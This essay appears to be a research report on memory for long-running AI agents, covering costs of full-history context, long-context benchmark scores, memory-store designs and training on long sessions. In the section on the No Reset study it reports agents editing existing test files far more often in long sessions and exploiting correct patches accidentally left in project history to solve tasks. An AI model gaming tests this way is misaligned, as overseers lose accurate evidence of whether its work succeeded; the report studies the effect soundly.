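In 2024, Google's researchers tested Gemini 1.5 on inputs of up to 10 million tokens, mostly by asking it to find planted facts, but the company offered customers a window of one million tokens and later two million. Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 with an advertised window of 10 million tokens. It had trained the model on sequences of 256,000 tokens, and its evidence for the larger window was a test of finding planted text and a measure of how well the model predicts long stretches of code. In August 2024, the startup Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a window of 100 million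 tokens, but did not release it at the time. Magic's published evidence was a synthetic test in which the model follows chains of random strings.

These tests show that a model can accept 10 million tokens and find something in them. An agent that keeps its whole history in context needs that ability, but that ability alone is far from sufficient. METR does not count finding a planted sentence as a long task, and no agent in these tests worked for days and then relied on what it had learned at the start. How accurately models use even a million tokens is a separate question from what the tokens cost.

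### Measured costs of the alternatives

External memory also has costs, which are easy to miss because most arise before anyone asks a question. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of giving a model access to its past, including putting all of it in the prompt. The paper's main test has five chat histories of about 360,000 tokens each, with 60 questions per history.

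With GPT-4.1-mini, the full-history approach took about 38 seconds per question. Mem0, which uses a language model to distil the history into short facts, took less than a tenth of a second, not counting the time needed to build its store of facts. In a second set-up, with an open model running on one H100, building the stores for the five histories took about four hours in total. If the two set-ups are at all comparable, Mem0 saves time only after about 75 questions per history.

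Omri and colleagues measured the energy this second set-up used from the first write to the last of the 300 answers.

| System | How it stores the history | Correct answers | Total time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword index, no language model | 47.0% | 16 min | 582 kJ |
| HippoRAG v2 | Graph of facts and passages | 44.3% | 44 min | 1,339 kJ |
| Mem0 | Short facts that a model writes and updates | 32.0% | 4.0 h | 4,878 kJ |
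| Letta | Notes that the agent manages with tool calls | 27.7% | 14.4 h | 15,429 kJ |

Letta used 26 times as much energy as the BM25 keyword index and gave fewer correct answers. Some of BM25's lead comes from the questions, many of which reward exact matches, but the study still suggests that external memory systems differ widely in how much compute they need. Some take almost none to build, while the most elaborate have a model repeatedly reread and rewrite the store. As Omri and colleagues extended a history from 64,000 tokens to about a million, the agent-managed systems' token use grew faster than the history, because each new entry set off more checks against old ones. Moving the history out of the context window could therefore save compute on attention but add a growing amount for maintaining the memory store.

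Retrieval from the store, however, took almost as little time at a million tokens as at 64,000. The stores were also small, with HippoRAG v2 needing 62 megabytes and Mem0 needing 12, compared with 890 for the smallest key-value cache in the table above.

The memory store can also fall out of date if writing to it is slow. In a test that started a new session every five seconds, systems that took ten seconds or more to save a session either delayed the next one or answered from memory that lacked the newest results. This would rarely be a problem for a coding agent whose sessions last for hours.

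The energy comparison covers only the nine external systems, so it's unknown how much energy the full history would have used. Omri and colleagues also evaluate the full-history approach under conditions that may be going out of date. They argue that stored caches do not survive between sessions because providers delete them to free memory. DeepSeek's 72-hour storage removes much of that problem, and asking sixty questions about one unchanging history is an ideal use for it. The histories in the study are also conversations, and an agent working on a codebase would consult its history far more than 60 times.

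### How far falling prices go

These are 2026 costs, and they may fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $5.3 million for a month of full history would shrink to about $410,000 in a year, $32,000 in two and $2,400 in three. A company that wanted agents to run for months might then prefer to wait, rather than have its engineers build memory software that cheaper tokens would make unnecessary. The DeepSeek models are some evidence for waiting, since one generation cut the cache to a tenth and a variant released months later shrank it again.

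But the 13-fold figure measures the fall in the cost of matching a fixed benchmark score, and much of such a fall can come from smaller models matching older, larger ones. Someone who wants the best available agent does not get that discount. Willison notes that Fable 5.2 costs only 20% less than before. The rate also varies greatly with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. None of these estimates covers the price of rereading a very long history, which depends more on memory and data transfer than answering a short question does.

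The supply of compute is another limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the world's capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year. If every agent needed a hundred times as much compute because its history was a hundred times longer, three years of growth at that rate would all go to longer histories, leaving none for more agents or better models. Sparse attention would considerably reduce the compute needed, but many more people will also want to run agents.

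Falling token prices also make external memory cheaper. A call that reads 20,000 retrieved tokens falls in price at the same rate as one that reads 100 million, and remains thousands of times smaller. Price alone will therefore never favour keeping the full history in context. At most, the price will fall low enough to ignore, and the choice will then depend on whether a model works better with the full history in context.

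## How well do models use very long contexts?

The best model can now pick out one passage from several near-identical ones in a context of up to a million tokens. Some leading models scored below 40% on this test as recently as March 2026. Models are worse at combining facts scattered across a text of that length. Agents also tend to be less reliable when the context holds a long record of their own earlier work, and improvements in finding passages don't seem to fix this.

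### What the tests ask for

The simplest test is to hide a sentence in a long text about other things and ask the model to retrieve it. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber hid one in a collection of essays and asked, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The hidden sentence says the best advice was to write every week. The question and the sentence share most of their words, so a model can find the answer by doing little more than matching words.

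MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a harder test. The model reads a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for similar pieces of writing, and must then reproduce one of them. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Matching words finds every tapir poem, so the model must also track their order. The usual version includes eight similar pieces.

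Other tests require the model to use many facts at once. In GraphWalks, the text is a long list of links between nodes with random names, and the model has to follow the links outward from one node, which is called breadth-first search (BFS). For example, if A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E, then the nodes two steps from A are D and E. In the real test, the links are spread over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and missing one early in the search spoils every later step.

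An agent also has to act consistently with a long record, which Chen and colleagues call coherence. Its actions should reflect a single, evolving understanding of the goal and the plan, without drifting or contradicting earlier commitments. Developers test this with long tasks because short questions can't measure it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses ProgramBench, which gives an agent a compiled program, such as the database SQLite, and its documentation. The agent must write new source code that behaves the same way, without using the internet or decompiling the original. Hidden tests then compare the two programs' behaviour.

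### From the middle of the text to length itself

An early worry was that models' accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in the context. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, giving them up to 30 short passages, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only that passage and 56.1% when given none. With 20 or 30 passages and the relevant one in the middle, it could do worse than with no passages. The inputs were only a few thousand tokens long, and a version of the model with four times the context window did no better on inputs that fit in both windows.

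By 2025, the position of a sentence in the text mattered less, at least when models only had to find it. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, with a sentence hidden at 11 different positions. Accuracy did not differ notably between positions, but it still fell as the text got longer. It fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence shared less wording, and when the text contained similar but wrong answers, such as advice from a college professor when the question asked for advice from a classmate.

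Chroma also asked models questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens, and compared their answers with those they gave from just the relevant extracts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the extracts. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates, although it did. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in long contexts doing badly, but researchers elsewhere found similar results with a stricter test.

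*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer prompts hurt performance even when a model can retrieve all the information it needs. The researchers put everything needed to solve a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with filler in between. They separately checked whether the model could recite the problem word for word. With the text stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy dropped by 24 points.

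Even adding blank space to a prompt hurt performance. In one example, the prompt gave $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$, followed by 25,000 spaces. The model calculated that $x_2$ was 100, but then responded that a value needed to find $x_3$ was missing. Larger commercial models were mostly less affected. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points when blank space was added, though a Claude model lost 68 on one test.

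Du and colleagues also found that a model could regain accuracy by copying out the relevant material and then solving the problem in a fresh, short prompt. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had lost less accuracy, gained at most four points on a different test.

### Scores at a million tokens

Those models are old now. The table shows results for newer ones, most of them from the developers' own tests.

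| Model | Test | Shorter context (tokens) | Near 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MRCR, 8 lookalikes | 84.9% (128,000–256,000) | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | MRCR, 8 lookalikes | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, 8 lookalikes | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, 8 lookalikes | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, BFS | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 |
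| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, BFS | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 |

The Gemini figures come from CodingFleet, the GPT-5.4 figure from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the other two MRCR rows from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The GraphWalks figures come from Agentpedia, which takes them from Anthropic's June system card. Laboratories run MRCR in different ways, so it is safest to compare models from the same developer. OpenAI's MRCR score between 512,000 and a million tokens rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about half a year. Willison thinks the company may have overcome one of the field's ongoing challenges.

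Anthropic's progress has been less steady. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports scores of 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78.3% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, but CodingFleet lists only 32.2% for the later Opus 4.7. A new model can apparently get worse at using long contexts while improving at other things.

Models still find it harder to combine facts as the context gets longer. Mythos 5 scores about 12 points lower on GraphWalks at a million tokens than at 256,000. Some of that drop is probably because a longer GraphWalks text contains a bigger graph, which makes the problem itself harder. On a simpler GraphWalks task, listing only the nodes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scores 97.5 at a million tokens. So it can find the links, but loses most of its points when it has to follow them through several steps.

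On ProgramBench, Fable 5.1 passes 87.6% of the hidden tests, in runs that sometimes fill its whole million-token window. The benchmark has no shorter versions of these tasks for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the failures are due to length. The original programs are also well-known open-source projects, and the model may remember parts of their code from training.

Scores beyond a million tokens still come mainly from the narrow tests that Google, Meta and Magic ran.

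### Why length does harm

Hong and colleagues say they can't explain the effect. Commonly suggested causes are a shortage of long training examples, competition among tokens for attention, and the way models represent position.

Long texts make up a small share of many models' training data. MPT-30B, one of the models in the 2023 study, was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192, the length of its full window. Liu and colleagues also tested encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the answer. These models used information about equally well wherever it appeared in texts no longer than those they were trained on, but in longer texts they used information in the middle less well, as other models did.

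Competition arises because attention weights add up to one, so extra tokens can draw weight away from the useful ones. Suppose one useful token scores $s$ higher than each of the other $n - 1$ tokens. Its share of the attention is then

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

For the useful token to get a share of one half, $s$ must be about 6.9 at a thousand tokens and 13.8 at a million. The model therefore has to separate the useful token from the rest much more sharply in the longer context, which is hard when near misses score almost as high. This is consistent with the damage near misses do in Hong and colleagues' tests, and with the finding that blank space generally does less harm than essays.

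Competition from the filler can't fully explain the decline, though. In another experiment, Du and colleagues blocked all attention to the filler, so the model attended to the same words as in the short version, only with a larger distance between them. Llama's score on a coding test still fell from 57% to 7% with 30,000 blocked tokens. This points to position encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in a transformer's input. Distances that were rare in training may produce signals that the network handles badly.

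Du and colleagues also put the problem right next to the question, with all the spaces in front of both. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points, even though the distance between problem and question hadn't changed. They conclude that length itself reduces accuracy. The results could also mean that competition from the filler and distance both reduce it, since blocking the filler removed only the competition and moving the problem removed only the distance. The experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, and nobody has shown that the same causes explain the remaining loss of accuracy in today's best models.

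These explanations also overlap. Models may handle large distances poorly only because their training included so few of them, in which case more long training examples could fix the problem without a new kind of network. The rapid rise in MRCR scores is compatible with this, but developers rarely disclose how much of a gain came from training and how much from changes to the attention mechanism.

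### A context full of the agent's own work

In most of these tests, the filler is unrelated to the task. An agent's context is full of related text, such as old versions of the file it is editing, errors from bugs it has already fixed, and its own plans, some of which were wrong. Much of this text resembles what the agent needs now, so it can mislead the agent as near misses do.

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a history by having agents do up to 40 tasks in a single session, instead of starting each with an empty context as they normally would. Some tasks came from GAIA2, in which an assistant handles email, calendars and contacts on a simulated phone. The others were 420 real programming issues from SWE-Bench Pro, in the order they arose in each project. The agent kept its conversation and its own files throughout, but the researchers restored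 the project's code to the right starting point for each programming issue. An earlier bad patch therefore couldn't break a later task, and each result could be compared with a fresh attempt at the same task.

With a 200,000-token window that was summarized whenever it filled up, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on average as with fresh starts, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 5.9 points lower. But GPT-5.4 became less reliable on the programming tasks. Its average fell by only 0.2 points, while the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. This inconsistency makes it hard to leave an agent unsupervised for a month.

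The agents also did less work per task, writing 20 to 60% fewer tokens. On GAIA2 this drop began with the second task, long before the context window was full. Some of the drop was sensible, because an agent that has just worked on a project doesn't need to reread all of its files. But the agents were also careless. One wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without removing the limit. Runs with scripts of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything. This comparison is observational, so the tasks may have differed. DeepSeek's model changed existing test files 542 times over the programming sequences, compared with 56 times when it started fresh.

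An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its history of earlier tasks. In a pilot run, the researchers accidentally left the correct patches in the project's hidden history. The agents discovered them during the early tasks, and by the third task they were solving everything. No agent that started each task fresh did this, because each reset erased the discovery.

The most direct evidence on window size comes from repeating the programming tasks with a million-token window, which let the agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history instead of a summary. All three models did worse than with a 200,000-token window. Compared with fresh starts, GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 15.1. This order doesn't match MRCR scores at a million tokens, where GPT-5.4 scores about half as much as Opus 4.6. MRCR tests whether a model can find an old passage, but the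 programming tasks evidently also depend on judging how far to rely on it.

But a very small window was also harmful on GAIA2, where a 32,000-token limit forced frequent summaries and cut accuracy by 2 to 12 points even on single tasks.

The million-token result supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. Froger and colleagues tested only models older than GPT-6 Astra, none with comparable scores. The tasks were also independent, so an agent could solve each one without its history. When later work depends on earlier decisions, a summary that omits one of them could hurt performance more than a cluttered context does.

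### Training on long histories

Froger and colleagues then tried to remove the problem by training. They used Muse Glimmer-30B, a much smaller model from Meta, which suffered badly in long sessions. For each training example they had it work through earlier tasks until the history exceeded about 100,000 tokens, failures and summaries included. From that point it practised on six more tasks in a row. The reward for task $i$ was

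$$R_i = 0.85\, r_i + 0.15\, \bar r_{>i}$$

where $r_i$ is the score on the task itself and $\bar r_{>i}$ the average score on the later ones. The last task counted only its own score. A shortcut that helped now but caused trouble two tasks later therefore earned less.

To see whether the long history or the sequence mattered, they trained other copies of the model on the same tasks without one or both. All the training tasks were phone-assistant tasks, and none involved programming. The results on programming were as follows.

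| Extra training | Fresh start | Long session | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six-task sequences, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Six-task sequences after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Ordinary practice on single tasks didn't help. Practice after a long history removed more than two thirds of the loss, even when each exercise was only one task. Adding the sequences hardly changed accuracy, but the model wrote 21 to 41% fewer tokens than with the history alone. It also went back to checking its work, spending 2.7 turns per programming task on tests in long sessions, up from about 1.1.

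Training the model to work with long, partly mistaken histories cut the loss from 20 points to six, without changing the network's architecture or the memory software. The original loss could easily have been mistaken for a limit of the transformer. A failure in a long session is therefore weak evidence for a new kind of model unless someone has first trained the existing kind on long sessions. However, Froger and colleagues have shown this for only one fairly small model. The larger models lost less to begin with, at least with a 200,000-token window.

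The result also gives only limited support to the idea that bigger windows will be enough. The researchers trained the model with a window of 128,000 tokens and then tested it with one of 200,000, but not with one of a million. A month of continuous work would produce a history roughly a thousand times as long as those used in training. Training a model on many histories of that length would be expensive, so developers would have to rely on what it learns from short histories carrying over to long ones, or keep the working context short. OpenAI keeps the working context short in Codex even with GPT-6 Astra, which can now keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

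## How do agents keep information outside the context window?

Every design for external memory has a writing rule, which determines what the agent saves and in what form, and a reading rule, which determines what goes back into the context window and when. These are the $U$ and $R$ of Du's equations, and *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory in the same two terms. A search engine over a fixed set of documents has only a reading rule. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does not treat such a search engine as memory by itself, because memory also requires decisions about what to store, when to update it and what to delete.

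| Design | What goes into the store | How it gets back into the window |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the history | It stays there, in place of the original |
| Deleting tool results | Nothing, only a placeholder in the window | The agent runs the tool again |
| Notes in files | Whatever the agent chooses to write down | The agent opens the file |
| Complete log | Every action and result | The agent searches it with code |
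| Similarity search | Passages or short facts, indexed by meaning | Software inserts the closest matches |
| Graphs and trees | Items and the links between them | Software follows the links |
| Paging | Text that moves out of the window | The model calls a search function |
| Calls on slices | The whole text | Further model calls read it piece by piece |

The codebase example shows how much the choice matters. In week one, a login test fails at random, and the agent tries to fix it by raising a database timeout from 5 seconds to 30. The test passes, but that night the build hangs because other jobs are waiting for the same connection, and the agent undoes the change. In week four, the login test starts failing again, and raising the timeout looks like the obvious fix.

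### Shrinking the history

The crudest way to make room is to drop the oldest text first, which would lose the failed fix within a day. Compaction, which Codex uses, keeps a summary instead. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version in which software adds up the tokens after every response and, once the total passes a threshold (100,000 by default), prompts the model to write the summary. The model then continues from that summary alone.

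The writing rule here is the prompt for the summary. Anthropic's default prompt instructs the model to cover the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and any other context worth preserving. The discoveries should include which approaches failed and why, so the first summary after the failed fix will probably mention the timeout.

But summaries have to leave out most of the original text. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) had an agent read eight long reviews about ageing in laboratory animals. Compaction turned about 330,000 tokens of documents and notes into a 2,783-token summary, a ratio of roughly 120 to 1. Isabella He expected such a summary to keep the facts central to the task but lose individual values from the appendix tables.

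The next summary summarises this one. At 3.75 million new tokens a day, an agent that compacts at 100,000 tokens would compact about 810 times in three weeks. If each rewrite keeps the record of the failed fix with probability $p$, the record survives $n$ rewrites with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, its chance of lasting three weeks is about 0.03%. An agent that compacts at a million tokens would compact only 79 times, which raises the chance to 45%. The formula is too pessimistic in one way, since a fact that has its own line in one summary will probably get a line in the next. Still, a larger window can help an agent that relies on compaction by making compaction rarer.

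According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can also change the rule by keeping the latest turns word for word and replacing the default prompt. A new prompt could tell the model to copy a list of failed fixes unchanged every time. This would preserve the record of the timeout, but only if the developer knew in advance that failed fixes would matter. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes encrypted summaries, which would prevent the developer from checking that the list was still there.

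A gentler method deletes only the output of old tool calls. In He's test, the text of the eight files made up 96% of the context by the end, and the agent had already taken notes on it. Anthropic's default rule starts at 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces each older one with a placeholder. The calls and the model's own commentary stay visible, so the model still has a record of what it read and can read it again. Deleting text invalidates the key-value cache from that point on, so Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time, to save enough to justify processing the rest again.

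This works well for files that haven't changed, but less well for the output of a crashed build, because the agent would have to restore the faulty code to see the same error again. Developers can exempt the output of particular tools from deletion for such cases.

### Notes in files

An agent can keep notes by saving what it chooses in a file that outlasts the session. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in one directory, and the developer's software carries them out. The harness adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to record progress along the way, with the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment."

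For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the agent create a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. In every later session, the agent should start by reading both, work on one feature at a time, and end by updating the log. It should tick off a feature only after testing it from end to end.

Whether the agent can look up the failed fix later depends on whether it decides to record it in week one. A progress log covers finished work and next steps, so an agent that follows the routine exactly could leave out the timeout change, which it has undone. If it does write "Raising the database timeout to 30 s fixes the login test but hangs the nightly build; don't retry", that line can last for months without losing detail. In week four the agent still has to open the right file, which is harder with five hundred files than with five.

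Notes also preserve information that compaction or deletion might remove. If the memory tool is on, the model receives a warning before Anthropic's deletion rule runs, so it can save what it needs. Du goes further and recommends that any agent running for more than a handful of sessions keep its full raw records in an external store.

### A complete log, searched with code

In Fox and colleagues' design, the harness appends every action and its result to a text file, along with a short statement of the agent's plan, without anyone deciding what is worth saving. The agent reads this log with tools that programming agents already have, such as short Python scripts and `grep`, which prints every line containing a given word. The log can hold more than ten million tokens, while the context window holds at most about a million.

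Fox and colleagues built the design for games in which the agent has to discover the rules or learn about dangers by dying. An agent can search the log for every change in its score to find out which moves mattered. In one game, the agent wrote a simulator based on its guess at the rules, replayed all its recorded moves in it, and corrected the guess wherever the simulated board differed from the recorded one. This test required the exact boards, so a summary would not have been enough.

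In the codebase example, the log contains the failed fix, but a search may not show that it failed. If the agent searches for the name of the login test, it will find the change to the timeout followed by a passing test, so the fix will appear to have worked. The build hung hours later, and the entry for that may not mention the login test. A search for "timeout" would also find the point where the agent undid the change, and a script could list every change that it reversed within a day. But the agent has to suspect that something went wrong before it knows what to look for.

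An agent can avoid choosing a search term by reading the whole history. Fox and colleagues mention recursive language models, which treat a long text as data in a programming session. The model writes code that cuts the text into slices, calls a model on each slice with a question such as "Did anyone try to fix this test, and what happened afterwards?", and combines the answers, so no call has to handle a long context. But reading a month's history this way takes more than a thousand calls of 100,000 tokens each. Unless a keyword search narrows the text first, one question would cost the same $900 as processing the history at full price. Slicing can also separate a cause from its effect. If the change to the timeout and the hung build are in different slices, the model that combines the answers has to connect them.

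### Searching by meaning

Keyword search fails when the question and the record use different words. Similarity search gets round this with an embedding model, a network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes such a list $m$ for every record when it saves it. When a question arrives, the software computes a list $q$ for the question and compares it with every $m$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

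$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert}$$

It then copies the few records with the highest scores into the window, so a question about "flaky authentication checks" can bring up a note about a login test that fails at random.

Some systems score memories on more than relevance. Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023, also ranked them by recency and importance, according to Chen and colleagues. Scoring by recency makes the failed fix harder to retrieve, because its three-week-old record scores lower on recency than yesterday's notes about other tests.

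Record size also matters. Du points out that very short records break a chain of reasoning into meaningless pieces, while very long ones make the useful part hard to find. The agent's immediate input can be a poor search query. If a user asks "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the search may return another question about a crash because its wording is more similar. One remedy is for the model to rewrite the question before searching.

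Mem0, one of the systems whose energy use Omri and colleagues measured, combines similarity search with a stricter writing rule. According to *HEAMS* (2026), a language model decides whether each new fact adds to, updates or deletes an old one. This keeps the store small and current, but could easily erase the failed fix. In week one the system saves that the timeout is 30 seconds. When the agent changes it back to 5 seconds, the model could reasonably update the saved fact to match. The store would then describe the code correctly but have no record that the agent had tried 30 seconds. If the model had saved the attempt and the hung build as one fact, similarity search would probably find it in week four, since the new problem closely resembles the first.

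### Graphs, trees and paging

Similarity search finds records that resemble the question, but *EvoDisco* (2026) notes that it offers little help with questions that need several linked facts. If someone asks the agent to upgrade the database library, the failed fix may matter, but the search may miss it because a note about a login test doesn't look much like an upgrade request. The agent's software can instead store the library, the timeout, the test and the build as separate items in a graph and record how they relate. It can then start at the library and follow the links to the build that hung.

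*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how such systems work. Zep stores facts in a graph with timestamps. When a fact stops being true, it marks the fact as invalid but keeps it, so both timeout values could remain with their dates. MemTree arranges memories in a tree, with general summaries near the root and details further down. A-MEM links short notes to one another and revises old notes when new ones arrive.

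A language model or other software reads the raw text and creates the links. *AgentMemBench* (2026) warns that errors in recognising names and relations end up in the graph, and that following links can be too slow for agents that must respond at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues against starting with a graph or an embedding index. It describes a design review in which the plan included both before anyone had asked the system a question. It recommends starting with the records the agent produces, and adding similarity search only if keyword searches keep failing because the wording differs. An operator can see why a keyword search returned a record, but a similarity score or a link that a model invented is harder to check. The book calls this advice contested and says no strong evidence supports it.

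Much of the work on external stores still follows MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It borrows from operating systems, which make a computer seem to have more working memory than it does by moving data to disk and back. MemGPT treats the context window as the working memory. Outside the window, it keeps a searchable record of past messages and an archive with similarity search. The model itself moves information by calling functions, such as one that adds a line to the part of memory that always stays in the window and one that searches the archive. Text that leaves the window can therefore still be retrieved, whereas compaction alone would lose it. MemGPT's successor, Letta, appears in Omri and colleagues' comparison. Codex searches earlier windows in much the same way.

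### Training a model to manage its memory

Most of these designs leave important decisions to a model that never practised making them. Reinforcement learning can supply the practice. Du describes Agentic Memory, a system from 2026 that gives a model tools to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information, and trains it to use them. The training method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

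$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over the attempts and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviation. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. If attempts that saved the error message succeed more often than attempts that didn't, the model learns to save error messages, and nobody has to write a rule about them. Du reports that models trained in this way discovered useful habits such as summarising before the window is full.

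MemAgent applies the same idea to a single long text. It reads the text in pieces and keeps only a short memory, which it overwrites after each piece. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the memory is 1,024 tokens long. The agent learns what to keep through training.

Training agents to take good notes is hard because a note may not become useful until much later. Chen and colleagues point out that the credit for writing something down depends on the later step that uses it. The note about the timeout brings no reward until week four, and training on thousands of month-long projects would be extremely expensive. Developers can train on shorter tasks and hope that the habits carry over, as they did from phone tasks to programming in Froger and colleagues' work.

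MemRL, which *EvoDisco* mentions, doesn't change the model's weights and instead learns a value for each note based on how useful the note has been. In the other systems, training changes the weights but ends before the agent starts work. All of them are therefore ordinary models with memory software, and they are evidence for the software claim.

### Completeness against ease of finding

Fox and colleagues see a trade-off in all these designs. Saving less makes the store easier to search, but a selective rule for what to save may discard details that turn out to matter later.

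Du's equations show why a better reading rule can't repair the loss. Suppose two histories differ only in whether the agent tried the timeout. If $U$ leaves the same memory after both, the reading rule $R$ returns the same text for both, and the agent will do the same thing in week four whether or not it has already failed. Zhou and colleagues likewise found in experiments that each layer of summarising or fact extraction discards more information.

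The problem with a large store is that searches return false matches. Storage space is not the constraint, as Du expects, since a month's history is only about half a gigabyte of text. The agent in the earlier cost estimate makes about 118,500 calls in a month, and each adds nearly a thousand tokens to the history. If a search wrongly matches 1% of these entries, it returns more than a million irrelevant tokens, enough to fill the largest common context window. At the same error rate, a search of 500 short notes returns five wrong entries.

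Code reduces this problem because the agent can combine conditions, count matches before printing them, and restrict a search to certain dates. Fox and colleagues argue that the trade-off has therefore become less severe as programming agents have improved. An agent can also keep both kinds of record, with short notes that point to the relevant parts of a complete log. The notes then only have to lead the agent to the right place. The agent can still miss details that no note points to and no search matches, but it can recover them later if it learns what to ask for, which it can't do after compaction alone.

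### What researchers work on

Of the 397 papers on memory and context management in Chen and colleagues' survey, 294 deal with external stores and 103 with managing the context itself. They suggest that stores attract more work because the context window doesn't limit their size. The survey didn't separately count work on storing memories in a model's weights, so its figures don't show how common that approach is.

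Han and colleagues see another advantage over weights, which is that people can trace where an entry in a store came from.

Mixed memory stores are now common. Of the 14 systems Zhou and colleagues classify, four keep plain sequences of text or facts, four use graphs or trees, and six combine several forms. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) observes that the form of the store usually determines how an agent reads it. Agents follow links in graphs and use similarity search for notes. Some systems run several kinds of search and merge the results, which finds more information but takes more calls.

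None of the 14 relies on plain files or on a complete log that the agent searches with code. Yet *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) lists files as one of three main designs in practical use, with Claude Code as an example. The other two are embedding indexes and graphs. So counts of papers are a poor guide to what long-running programming agents use. They may also overstate how much work is left on retrieval. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the main surveys agree that retrieval is fairly well understood and that the hardest problem is keeping stored information correct.

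### Could a store make up for any limit of the model?

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, argues mathematically that an ordinary model with an external store can carry out any computation. The argument starts from the observation that a model with a fixed window and no randomness is a finite automaton. It can respond to only finitely many inputs, so there are problems it can't solve for inputs of every length. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape that it can read and write. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any program that any computer can run.

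Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to a store of named values. At each step, simple software fetches a prompt from the store, fills in any values the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. The model replies with new values, which the software saves before fetching the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this system imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, with each cell of the machine's tape kept as a value in the store. In state A, for example, if the current cell contains 0, the machine leaves the 0, moves one cell right and goes to state B.

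Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, and because one state ignores the symbol, only 29 need checking. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts without changing the model's weights, and the model answered each correctly. So if the system matches the Turing machine at one step, it also matches it at the next, and so at every step.

One objection is that the software around the model did some of the computation. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) accept that this weakens the earlier result and remove the software. In their version, the model adds its output to the end of a long sequence while its context window moves along from the start, so the sequence serves as the store. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system.

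So a finite context window does not by itself put any task beyond an ordinary model. With a large enough external store, a current model could in principle simulate any new architecture that runs on a computer, including one whose weights change as it learns. The argument that long-running agents need a new kind of model must therefore be based on speed, cost or reliability.

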